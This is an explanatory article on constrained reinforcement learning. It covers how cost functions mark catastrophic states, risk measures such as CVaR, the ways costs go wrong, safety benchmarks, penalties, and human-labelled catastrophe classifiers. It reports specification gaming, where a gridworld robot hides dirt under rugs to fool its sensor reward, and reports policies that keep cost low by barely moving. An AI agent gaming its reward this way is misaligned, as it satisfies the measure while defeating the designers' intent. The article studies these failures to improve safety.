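# Specifying and learning the cost function that labels catastrophic states in constrained reinforcement learning

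## What does the cost function do in constrained reinforcement learning, and how can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per trajectory. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play games, control robots and cool data centres, and more recently to fine-tune language models.

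In constrained reinforcement learning, a cost function gives each state and action a number for harm, separate from the reward. Training raises the reward while keeping the total cost within a limit set by the designers, and the algorithm works out how much reward to give up to stay within it. This works as intended only if the cost function correctly identifies which states are catastrophic, and the standard theory assumes that it does. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), for example, the environment supplies the costs. A simulator can do this because a programmer has already written the rule, but in a warehouse or a hospital somebody has to write or learn a substitute.

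The true cost is the harm that the designers mean to limit, denoted $c$ for one step and $C$ for a whole trajectory. The cost model is the written or learned rule that training uses in its place, denoted $\hat c$ for one step and $\hat C$ for a trajectory.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It has states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a budget $d$. The task is to solve

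$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, unless $\gamma = 1$, when all steps count equally. $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ denote the two averages.

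Many algorithms turn this into a problem without a constraint by putting a price on cost. They maximise $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier: the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. Training alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it changes the price. In the version that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use in *CSPO*, the second move is

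$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big]_+,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $[x]_+$ means $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. If the measured cost is above the budget, the price goes up; if it is below, the price comes down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose a warehouse robot's episode is one shift, with $\gamma = 1$. On its fast route, the robot strikes a person in 0.2 per cent of shifts, or one in 500. The designers put the damage at 100 for those shifts and zero for all others, so the mean cost is $0.002 \times 100 = 0.2$ per shift. The fast route earns a reward of 110, a slower route earns 100 at a mean cost of 0.05, and the budget is 0.1. The fast route scores better as long as its extra 10 units of reward exceed $\lambda \times 0.15$, which means $\lambda$ must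 be below about 67. With $\eta = 100$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero, each round on the fast route adds 10 to $\lambda$. After seven rounds $\lambda$ reaches 70 and the slow route scores better. But the slow route is under budget, so $\lambda$ then falls to 65 and the robot returns to the fast route. From then on, training cycles through one fast round and two slow ones, with an average cost of exactly 0.1.

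Real training runs oscillate in much the same way. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the oscillations to a delay in the multiplier, which is still low when violations begin and still high after they have stopped. To counter this, they apply an extra correction to the policy whenever the constraint is violated. Other methods borrow from control engineering. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), a feedback controller sets the multiplier to control the current cost.

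Better control of the multiplier $\lambda$ does not correct a wrong cost function. The algorithm updates $\lambda$ using an average of $\hat C$, and it updates the policy using cost predictions from a network trained on the same records. Neither update uses the true cost $C$. If $\hat c$ is zero in a state where somebody gets hurt, $\lambda$ does not rise in response, the policy update does not discourage visiting that state, and the constraint is recorded as satisfied.

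Methods called "robust" often don't protect against a wrong cost function, because they address uncertainty about the dynamics instead. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots against the worst case in a set of possible dynamics, to allow for wear and uncalibrated sensors. They adjusted the Lagrange multiplier using the worst-case cost estimate over that set, but kept the cost function $c$ fixed.

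Rare harm gives a poor training signal even when the cost model is perfect. In a batch of 100 shifts, the robot strikes nobody with probability $0.998^{100}$, about 82 per cent. The measured cost is then zero, and the weight on the cost penalty falls. Most of the remaining batches contain exactly one strike and show a mean cost of 1, ten times the budget. *BCPPO* (2026), an algorithm motivated partly by the scarcity of data on rare events, penalises actions on which several separately trained cost predictors disagree.

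### Harm that accumulates and harm that happens once

Some costs add up from step to step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out, so the total energy it uses must stay below the battery's charge. The CMDP fits this example well because the budget is a physical quantity that each step reduces.

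Other costs are labels, and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses both kinds. It assigns a binary cost when a robot hits a solid obstacle, breaks a speed limit, leaves a permitted region or touches the ground with a restricted limb. It assigns a graded cost that grows as the robot sinks into a hazard region or rises above a height limit. When the binary label marks an irreversible catastrophe, summing it over steps is awkward. Standard algorithms assume that the system can get from any state back to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption fails in many applications because a system cannot recover by itself after a catastrophic action.

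Summing costs also makes different harms interchangeable. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 0.1 each time the warehouse robot scuffs a shelf. A robot that scuffs two shelves every shift and never touches a person has a mean cost of 0.2 per shift. The robot that strikes a person once every 500 shifts has the same mean cost. Both meet a budget of 0.2, so they count as equally safe under the constraint.

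A budget on the average cost also does not rule out catastrophes. If each strike costs 100, a budget of $d$ permits strikes in up to a fraction $d/100$ of shifts. At $d = 0.2$, a fleet of 100 robots working three shifts a day can strike about 219 people a year without exceeding the budget. This can happen even when training works correctly, because the constraint allows it. Since costs are never negative, a budget on the mean forbids all strikes only at $d = 0$. A robot that works near people can rarely meet that budget and still do its job.

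Algorithms that constrain expected cost can still far exceed the budget in their worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluates such algorithms, and in its three navigation tasks the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Changing the constraint did not reliably help on those tasks, because safe episodes either earned little reward or occurred too rarely. In the locomotion tasks, safe episodes were frequent and still earned a high reward. So whether the cost of the worst episodes can be controlled seems to depend a good deal on the task.

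A designer who cares about the probability of catastrophe can still get a guarantee from an average, at a price. Let the cost be 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, a fact known as the union bound:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

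Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose a cost whose budget implies a probability of staying safe. For an episode of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated probability $\delta$ of becoming unsafe, an unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and a safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the undiscounted total is at most zero on average, the policy stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. Dividing by the number of steps is essential, because a rule that each step be safe with 99 per cent probability on average would permit ten unsafe steps in every shift of 1,000 steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that safety on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole trajectory.

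A policy that meets the cumulative limit also meets the limit on the probability of entry, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone in 0.5 per cent of shifts and stays there for 40 steps each time. It meets a 1 per cent limit on the probability of entry, but it averages 0.2 unsafe steps per shift. That is twenty times what the cumulative version allows, so its policy would be rejected in training.

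### Five measures of risk

A risk measure turns the distribution of total cost into one number, which the budget limits. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most CMDP methods use cumulative cost, typically its mean. The table gives the mean and its main alternatives, with their values for the warehouse robot. Throughout, $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes in the tail.

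| Measure | Definition | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | 0.2 |
| Probability of exceeding a limit $\eta$ (a chance constraint keeps it below $\varepsilon$) | $\mathbb{P}(C > \eta)$ | 0.002, for any $\eta$ from 0 up to just below 100 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | $\min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}$ | 0 at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\min_\nu \{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)_+]\}$ | 20 at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
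| Worst case | $\min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C \le z) = 1\}$ | 100 |

A chance constraint and a VaR constraint are equivalent, since $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le \eta$ holds exactly when $\mathbb{P}(C > \eta) \le \alpha$. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision. VaR has two weaknesses, and both affect the robot example. First, it ignores severity. At $\alpha = 0.01$, VaR is zero whether a strike does damage of 100 or a million, because strikes happen in fewer than one shift in a hundred. If a strike does damage of 100, VaR jumps from zero to 100 once $\alpha$ falls below 0.002.

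The other weakness is that VaR can rise when risks combine. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) discusses this problem for financial portfolios. Six such robots whose strikes are independent each have a VaR of zero at $\alpha = 0.01$, but the chance that at least one of them strikes somebody during a shift is $1 - 0.998^6$, about 1.2 per cent, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100. A safety officer using VaR to approve the robots one at a time would miss this combined risk.

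CVaR is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For the robot, the worst 1 per cent of shifts consists of the 0.2 per cent with a strike and another 0.8 per cent in which nothing happened:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}(C) = \frac{0.002 \times 100 + 0.008 \times 0}{0.01} = 20.$$

The formula in the table gives the same answer, with its minimum at $\nu = 0$, the VaR.

A common shortcut for computing CVaR leaves out the step of filling up the tail with harmless shifts. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for example, defines CVaR as the mean of the costs at or above the VaR, and equates this with the average of the cost quantiles over the tail. The two agree for continuous distributions but not for the robot, whose VaR is zero. Every shift costs at least zero, so the shortcut averages over all shifts and gives 0.2, while the average of the quantiles is 20. Acerbi and Tasche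 showed that the quantile definition works for any distribution with a finite mean loss, and that under it the CVaR of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. Binary catastrophe labels are discrete, so anyone who computes CVaR from them needs this general definition.

Conventions differ too. In Chow and colleagues, $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so their 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 here.

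CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same $\alpha$, so keeping CVaR within the budget also keeps the probability of exceeding the budget below $\alpha$. This is why *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative bound on VaR. The same paper finds that estimates of the CVaR constraint break down when violations are rare, as they are for the warehouse robot.

The worst case is the strictest of the five, because a constraint on it has to hold in every episode that can occur. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually achieve more safety and less reward. A toy experiment shows the difference between a penalty and a cap. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot whose reward came from a cheap dirt sensor. Without a penalty, the robot covered dirt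 with rugs and delivered none of it to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty of 2 for each covered piece and for dirt still in the robot's grip at the end. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two pieces out of four, but the final policy still left one penalized event, an undelivered piece. A hard cap of zero such events would have excluded it in every episode. Osei derives this guarantee but did not train with a cap.

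### Six ways for the cost to be wrong

All five measures take the distribution of $C$ as given, but training has only $\hat C$. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards that are missing from the specification from hazards that are specified but that the system underestimates. The survey concerns world models, which are learned predictors of what an action will lead to, but the distinction applies to any cost. Adding errors that overstate the cost, errors in timing and errors in the budget gives six kinds of error in total.

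| Error | What differs | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard left out | No term of $\hat c$ covers the harm | The cost covers strikes only, and the robot parks pallets in front of a fire exit |
| Missed catastrophe | $\hat c$ covers the harm but is zero in this catastrophic state | The detector takes a crouching worker for a box, so striking the worker costs nothing |
| False alarm | $\hat c$ marks a safe state as catastrophic | Brushing past a jacket on a hook counts as a strike |
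| Wrong magnitude | $\hat c$ is positive, as it should be, but the wrong size | A strike costs 10 instead of 100 |
| Wrong timing | The amount is right and falls on the wrong step | The cost arrives on contact, when braking can no longer help |
| Wrong budget | $\hat c$ is right and $d$ is not | Somebody enters 1 where the designers meant 0.1, which permits a strike every 100 shifts instead of every 1,000 |

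A hazard left out of the specification and a catastrophe the detector misses look identical in the training log, because both are recorded as zero cost when the cost should be large. They need different repairs. More images of crouching workers will improve the detector, but no number of images will make the cost model cover fire exits, because the designers didn't specify them. Wang and colleagues insist on separating the two errors so that a missing objective isn't mistaken for an inaccurate model, or the reverse. In practice, the distinction depends on what the designers wrote down. If the specification says "upright pedestrians", the crouching worker is a hazard left out.

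The cost function in Osei's gridworld leaves nothing out, which is rare because few real hazards can be listed completely. The proof that the cost equals the gap between sensor reward and true cleaning depends on a complete list of what can happen to a piece of dirt once it no longer registers on the sensor: the robot covers it, delivers it or carries it until time runs out. If the robot could also sweep dirt off the edge of the grid, the proof would fail and the same cost function would be incomplete.

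A single false alarm does not harm the people in the warehouse, but false alarms use up budget and send the robot on detours. They can also hide misses in the mean cost. If the detector misses half of the strikes and raises a false alarm, at a cost of 100, in 0.1 per cent of shifts, the measured mean is still 0.2, the same as the true value. That balance would hold only for the policy that produced it, since further training favours behaviour to which $\hat c$ assigns a low cost.

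A cost function can give the correct total for a shift and still cause problems if it assigns the cost at the wrong time. If cost first appears at the moment of impact, the algorithm has to work out from very few examples which earlier choice, perhaps a fast turn into a blind aisle, led to it. A check that looks at the cost one step at a time also gives no warning before the impact. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore uses layered thresholds in training, so that a learning signal arrives before any collision. Discounting adds another timing error by shrinking later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a strike with a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only about 0.66 to the sum. Chow and colleagues drop the discount from their chance constraint because, they argue, future threats often matter as much as present ones.

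An error in the magnitude of the costs is sometimes equivalent to an error in the budget $d$. Under a constraint on the mean, dividing every cost by ten has the same effect as multiplying the budget by ten, so adjusting $d$ can correct a uniform mistake in scale. But if the mistake is uneven, so that a light bump and a crushed leg both have a cost of 100, no budget makes the constraint weigh them correctly against each other.

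The budget can also be the right number applied to the wrong measure, which Wang and colleagues treat as an error in the criterion itself. A team that wants at most one strike per 1,000 shifts might write this as a mean cost budget of 0.1 per shift. The two are equivalent only if every strike has a cost of 100. If the cost model assigns 10 to a gentle push, the same budget allows one push every 100 shifts.

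## How are costs written by hand, and where do they fail?

In most research on constrained reinforcement learning, the cost function is a few lines of code in a simulator. A programmer picks something measurable, such as contact or speed, and decides which values count as harm. Any harm that doesn't change the measured quantity is assigned zero cost, so it is usually easy to think of a harmful case that the function misses.

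### Contact, distance, severity and formulas

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 when a stated event happens and 0 otherwise. The designers of the warehouse robot might use one for contact or one for a forbidden zone:

$$\hat c_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{robot touches a person}] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat c_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{robot is in the packing area}].$$

The contact indicator stays at zero if the robot knocks a crate off a shelf onto somebody, because the robot itself touched nobody. The zone indicator stays at zero if a packer steps out into the aisle and the robot hits them there. Contact indicators also add cost at every step of contact, so the total grows with duration. At 25 steps per second, a robot that leans on a worker's sleeve for two seconds gets a cost of 50, while a collision that throws the worker clear after two steps gets a cost of 2.

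A threshold cost can start before anyone gets hurt. Let $x_t$ be the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v_t$ the robot's speed in metres per second:

$$\hat c_t = \mathbf{1}[x_t < 1 \text{ and } v_t > 0.5].$$

A robot that travels at 3 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs $3^2/(2 \times 2) = 2.25$ metres to stop. When it is 1.5 metres from a worker in its path, it cannot stop in time, but the cost is still zero. The speed condition also misses slow harm, such as a 200-kilogram robot pinning a worker against a rack at 0.4 metres per second, where the cost stays zero.

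A graded scale gives worse harm a higher cost. Robots can't diagnose injuries, so the designers need a stand-in such as impact energy, $\tfrac12 m v^2$. The same robot carries 400 joules at 2 metres per second. If the designers set the cost of that impact at 100 and scale the rest in proportion, the cost on impact is

$$\hat c_t = 100 \times \frac{\tfrac12 m v_t^2}{400}.$$

Pinning the worker at 0.4 metres per second now has a cost of 4, because the impact is only 16 joules and the motor's continued pushing adds nothing to the cost. A budget of 0.1 per shift would permit this once every 40 shifts. A leaking drum of solvent has a cost of zero because it involves no impact.

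Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. A rule for the robot might be: at all times, if a person is within 2 metres, the robot's speed drops below 0.3 at some point in the next second. The degree to which a trajectory satisfies the rule, called its robustness, is

$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\Big(x_t - 2,\; \max_{t \le u \le t+1} (0.3 - v_u)\Big), \qquad \hat C = \max(0, -\rho).$$

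The inner maximum is used because an if-then rule holds whenever its condition is false or its consequence is true. Suppose that at the worst moment of a shift a worker is 1.2 metres away and the robot's lowest speed over the next second is 0.8. The two margins are $-0.8$ and $-0.5$, so $\rho$ is the larger, $-0.5$, and the cost is 0.5.

A robot can satisfy this rule and still hit people hard, because it only has to slow down once a second. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it can speed up for half a second and brake for half a second, reaching nearly 1.3 metres per second between dips. Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so a shift with a hundred equal lapses gets the same score as a shift with one. The formula also compares metres with metres per second, so the designers have to choose their relative scale.

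### What the benchmarks count as harm

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning, in 2019. Its simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), added more robots, speed limits and a pair of robotic hands.

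| Element | Benchmark | What costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (a circle on the floor) | Both | Being inside it |
| Vase (a light, fragile block) | Both | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar (a fixed obstacle) | Both | Touching it |
| Gremlin (a moving object) | Both | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Safety Gym | Pressing it |
| Boundary wall | Safety-Gymnasium | Crossing it outwards |
| Speed limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Exceeding it |
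| Finger joint | Safety-Gymnasium | Bending it beyond 10 degrees, although it can reach 20 |

By default, each Safety Gym cost is an indicator. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the kinds of cost into a single indicator, so a step in which the robot breaks a vase and hits a gremlin has a cost of 1, the same as a step in which it does only one of these.

Papers can describe the same cost differently. Ji and colleagues write that the speed cost is the robot's speed itself, while *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes it as a penalty for exceeding a limit. The results fit the second description, since a simulated running robot in one task earned a reward of about 3,025 at zero cost, which would be impossible if all movement incurred a cost. Users can also change the costs. For example, *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) used Safety Gym with a hazard cost that grows with the robot's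 depth inside the circle.

Much of what counts as harm in these benchmarks is a convention. In the easier of Safety Gym's two constrained goal tasks, hitting the one vase incurs no cost, but in the harder task, hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1. The easier pushing task likewise has a pillar that the agent can hit at no cost. On the easiest level of Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne racetrack, hitting the walls incurs no cost, so every policy has a total cost of zero.

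The budget is a convention too. Ray and colleagues left it to the human designer. Ji and colleagues set it to 25 for all their tasks and listed it with training settings such as the learning rates. With an indicator cost and episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 lets a robot spend 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe, whether that is speeding or touching a vase. *Safe CoR* (2024) set limits of 0.025 and 0.02 on two Safety Gym tasks. If these are averages per step, they come to 25 and 20 per 1,000-step episode. The limit used by He and colleagues was zero.

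Even the definition of a catastrophe can depend on the budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) set the budget at 25 and called an episode catastrophic if its total cost exceeded four times that, or 100. The FormulaOne simulator runs at 25 steps per second. If each step in contact costs 1, the budget allows one second of contact in a 40-second episode, and a catastrophe takes more than four seconds. A head-on crash that lasts ten steps costs 10, which is within the budget. On the paper's hardest driving task, which uses the MetaDrive simulator, a standard constrained algorithm had a catastrophe rate of 31.6 per cent, which is the share of episodes with a total cost above 100 and not the rate of fatal crashes.

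Conventions like these do little harm when researchers compare algorithms, because every algorithm faces the same ones. Ray and colleagues say their environments are inspired by practical safety problems but don't simulate them exactly. The conventions become a problem when someone treats a benchmark budget as evidence of how safe a robot would be around people.

### Late costs, idle policies and misleading logs

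Collision costs in driving simulators usually have the same timing error as the warehouse robot's cost, because they register only at contact. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get an earlier warning from a pretrained vision-language model, but on the racetrack none of the model's scores rose before contact.

The second recurring problem is that a policy can achieve a low cost by hardly moving. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a four-legged robot has to reach goals in a cluttered area. Without a constraint, it earned a reward of 42 at a cost of 123. Ji and colleagues trained it with eight constrained algorithms. All eight resulting policies earned a reward of less than 0.3, and seven had zero cost.

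Tetteh and Fleming found the same thing on the racetrack. None of their 1,000 evaluation episodes completed even one of the route's seven stages. Across six groups of trained policies, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled. Two of the groups account for much of that correlation. In the other four, average costs differed by a factor of 2.5 even though distances were similar, so distance doesn't fully explain the differences in cost. Still, a lower cost on that track is weak evidence of safer driving.

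The usual way of ranking algorithms makes this worse. Ray and colleagues count every policy that breaks the constraint as strictly worse than every policy that satisfies it. With a cost budget of 25, a parked robot therefore ranks above one that finishes its whole route at a cost of 26. Reporting task progress next to cost would show that the parked robot did nothing, and requiring a minimum level of progress would exclude it from the comparison.

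Evaluation software can also make correctly computed costs misleading. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) documents four defects in an evaluation setup built on Safety-Gymnasium, MetaDrive and OmniSafe, a library of training algorithms. All four change what the reported numbers refer to, without changing how the simulator computes a cost.

- The code turned the numbers of the supposedly new test scenarios into numbers of training scenarios. A request for scenario 10,007 loaded scenario 7, so the test measured performance on the training pool.
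- MetaDrive drew new traffic at every reset. Two runs of the same policy on the same scenario differed at all 1,000 steps, which ruins a paired comparison.
- Replays depended on the hardware. Five replays on the original group of machines matched exactly, and none of seven on other machines did.
- The logged reward included a bonus that the experimenters had added for training. In nine runs, the bonus made up more than 99 per cent of the logged reward.

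Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic, separated out the bonus, and accepted replays only from machines that passed a check. They kept the scenario defect the same for all the methods they compared, so the differences between methods are still meaningful, but the absolute catastrophe rates are probably too low.

Tetteh and Fleming's earlier paper shows how much the evaluation can matter. In a first evaluation on MetaDrive's medium setting, their method cut the catastrophe rate from 41 to 26 per cent. In the final evaluation, with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode, the rate was 26 per cent without the method and 28 per cent with it. The trained policies and the number of episodes also differed, so the traffic may not fully explain the change.

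### A budget or a penalty

Designers could replace the constraint with a large penalty, subtracted from the reward whenever something bad happens. They would then have to choose the right size for the penalty instead of the budget.

In the warehouse example, the slow route won once the multiplier passed about 67 per unit of cost. A strike costs 100, so a fixed penalty must exceed about 6,667 per strike to outweigh the fast route's extra 10 units of reward, because that route adds only 0.0015 strikes per shift. The fast route still wins at a penalty of 5,000, even though that sounds severe. If the company later doubles the reward for each delivery, the necessary penalty doubles too. A budget of one strike per 1,000 shifts doesn't need to change, because it limits harm directly and doesn't depend on what deliveries are worth.

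Ray and colleagues argue that designers cannot check before training which penalty will give the safety level they want. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does not account for safety during training. In 2017 experiments on Atari games, even large penalties failed to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving quickly, with separate constraints for traffic safety.

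Supporters of penalties answer that a cost function is just as hard to write as a reward, and that researchers usually set budgets so high that violations remain common. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore looked for the smallest penalty that is sure to work. They assume that the designers have listed the unsafe states and that entering one ends the episode. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest reward per step. Let $D$ be the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and let $K$ be the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. (Two equally safe policies have to be left out, or $K$ would be zero.) The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

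$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\Big\}.$$

A riskier policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in task reward, but it raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least $K$. Dividing this maximum gain by $K$ gives a penalty for unsafe endings that always outweighs the gain.

The formula is very conservative. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a shift has 1,000 steps and the two routes are the only options, so that $K = 0.0015$. The formula then gives a penalty of about 667,000, a hundred times what the robot needs. The penalty is this large because it has to work for every possible reward function, including one that gives the maximum reward at every step of the fast route and none on the slow one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards.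 That is false when the safest route also earns the most reward, because no penalty is then necessary. A smaller penalty was also sometimes enough in their own small example.

If there is a delay between a bad decision and the harm, the penalty has to be larger still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that costs $P$ at every later step. Assume predictable dynamics and a discount factor $\gamma$, and suppose an unsafe action leads to the trap within $H$ steps. Comparing the best case for the unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one gives

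$$P > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - R_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the required penalty rises from about 0.65 per step for a delay of 50 steps to about 151 per step for a delay of 500.

Since $D$ and $K$ are hard to measure, the practical version of ROSARL sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the system has predicted so far. This amounts to assuming $K = 1$. For the warehouse robot, the penalty would start at around 110, which is far too low, and rise only as strikes pulled the predictions down. In a Safety Gym task where the first contact with a hazard ended the episode, this method had far fewer failures than two constrained algorithms with a budget of zero, but it also earned less reward. Its policies are very risk-averse. It also has no degrees of harm, so it can't distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby,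 as Nangue Tasse and colleagues note.

### Searching for a better-shaped cost

A budget of zero doesn't produce zero violations in practice. He et al. trained two constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on Safety Gym, and both kept entering hazards. With a budget of $-1$, which no policy can meet, CPO stopped entering them, but its reward fell sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved as before.

They then tried costs that respond before contact. Let $x_t$ now be the distance to the nearest hazard. One version charged for every step that brought the robot closer:

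$$\hat c_t = \max(x_{t-1} - x_t,\, 0).$$

With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian reached nearly zero violations and a decent reward. CPO reached zero violations but a lower reward. The cost applies even when the hazard is far away, so it discourages much harmless movement.

Without the maximum, the cost becomes negative whenever the robot moves away, and both algorithms failed. The undiscounted sum of $x_{t-1} - x_t$ over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard, stop farther from it than it started, and finish with a negative total.

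AutoCost replaces this trial and error with an automatic search. It adds a learned extra cost to the original one. A neural network with 41 parameters computes the extra cost using only readings from the sensors that detect hazards or pillars. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains both algorithms with each. It keeps the 10% of networks with the fewest violations of the original cost, makes random changes to them and repeats. Once enough candidates reach zero violations, it selects the ones with the highest reward.

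The winning network assigns a cost to being near a hazard, which in effect adds a safety margin around the hazard. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations, including on a different task, with a different obstacle and with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did. The extra cost reduced rewards. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also led to zero violations, but it reduced rewards more.

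The best-performing cost function produces many false positives, because it assigns a cost to states in which nothing bad has happened. These false positives are why it works. Neither algorithm ever reduced the combined cost to the budget of zero, so the pressure to avoid hazards continued, and the original cost fell to zero. A cost model can therefore be less accurate than an indicator and still produce safer behaviour.

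The search can't discover new hazards because it scores every candidate by the hand-written cost. If that cost doesn't penalize hitting a vase, no candidate scores better for avoiding it. Even if it did, the network couldn't detect the vase, because its inputs cover only the listed obstacles.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A side-effect penalty is an attempt to cover the rest. Instead of naming hazards, it charges the system for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. One way to do this is to compare the state of the warehouse with the state it would be in if the robot had stood still:

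$$\hat c_t = \text{distance}(s_t,\, s_t^{\text{idle}}).$$

If the robot parks a pallet in front of the fire exit, the two states differ and the robot incurs a penalty, even though nobody mentioned fire exits. Ray and colleagues cite work of this kind and a related idea that treats the initial state as evidence of what people want. If a crowded warehouse has an empty space in front of a door, somebody probably keeps it clear on purpose.

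A simpler rule forbids only changes that the system can't undo. Ray and colleagues object that this also forbids good irreversible actions. For example, loading a parcel onto a departing lorry is irreversible, but it is the robot's job. The rule also doesn't forbid leaving the pallet at the fire exit, because the robot can undo that change at any time before a fire starts.

Comparing the warehouse with how it would be if the robot had stayed idle also causes problems. If the robot props up a shelf that is about to collapse, the warehouse differs from the idle version, so the robot is penalized for preventing an accident. The distance between the two versions also needs weights. If it only counts the objects moved, shifting 100 boxes by a centimetre is penalized more than breaking one worker's arm. Every delivery is a change too, so the designers have to exempt the changes they want and penalize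 the others. To do that, they need to know which changes matter, and if they had known that about the fire exit, they could have included it in the cost function from the start.

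## Can people label catastrophic states directly?

People can often recognise harm that they didn't think to list. A supervisor who wrote nothing about fire exits would still object to a pallet in front of one. The simplest learned cost relies on this ability: a person marks examples as catastrophic or safe, and a classifier learns to imitate the marks. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the classifier produces a score $p(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the cost model compares the score with a threshold $\tau$:

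$$\hat c(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[p(s,a) \ge \tau].$$

Lowering the threshold for labeling a state catastrophic means fewer missed catastrophes but more false alarms. Designers can use examples of harm instead of a formula for it, but someone has to review those examples.

### From a human overseer to a classifier

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried direct human labeling on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learning system proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the system received a penalty. The software recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

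The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network on these records. They set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. The network, which they called the Blocker, took over from the person for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

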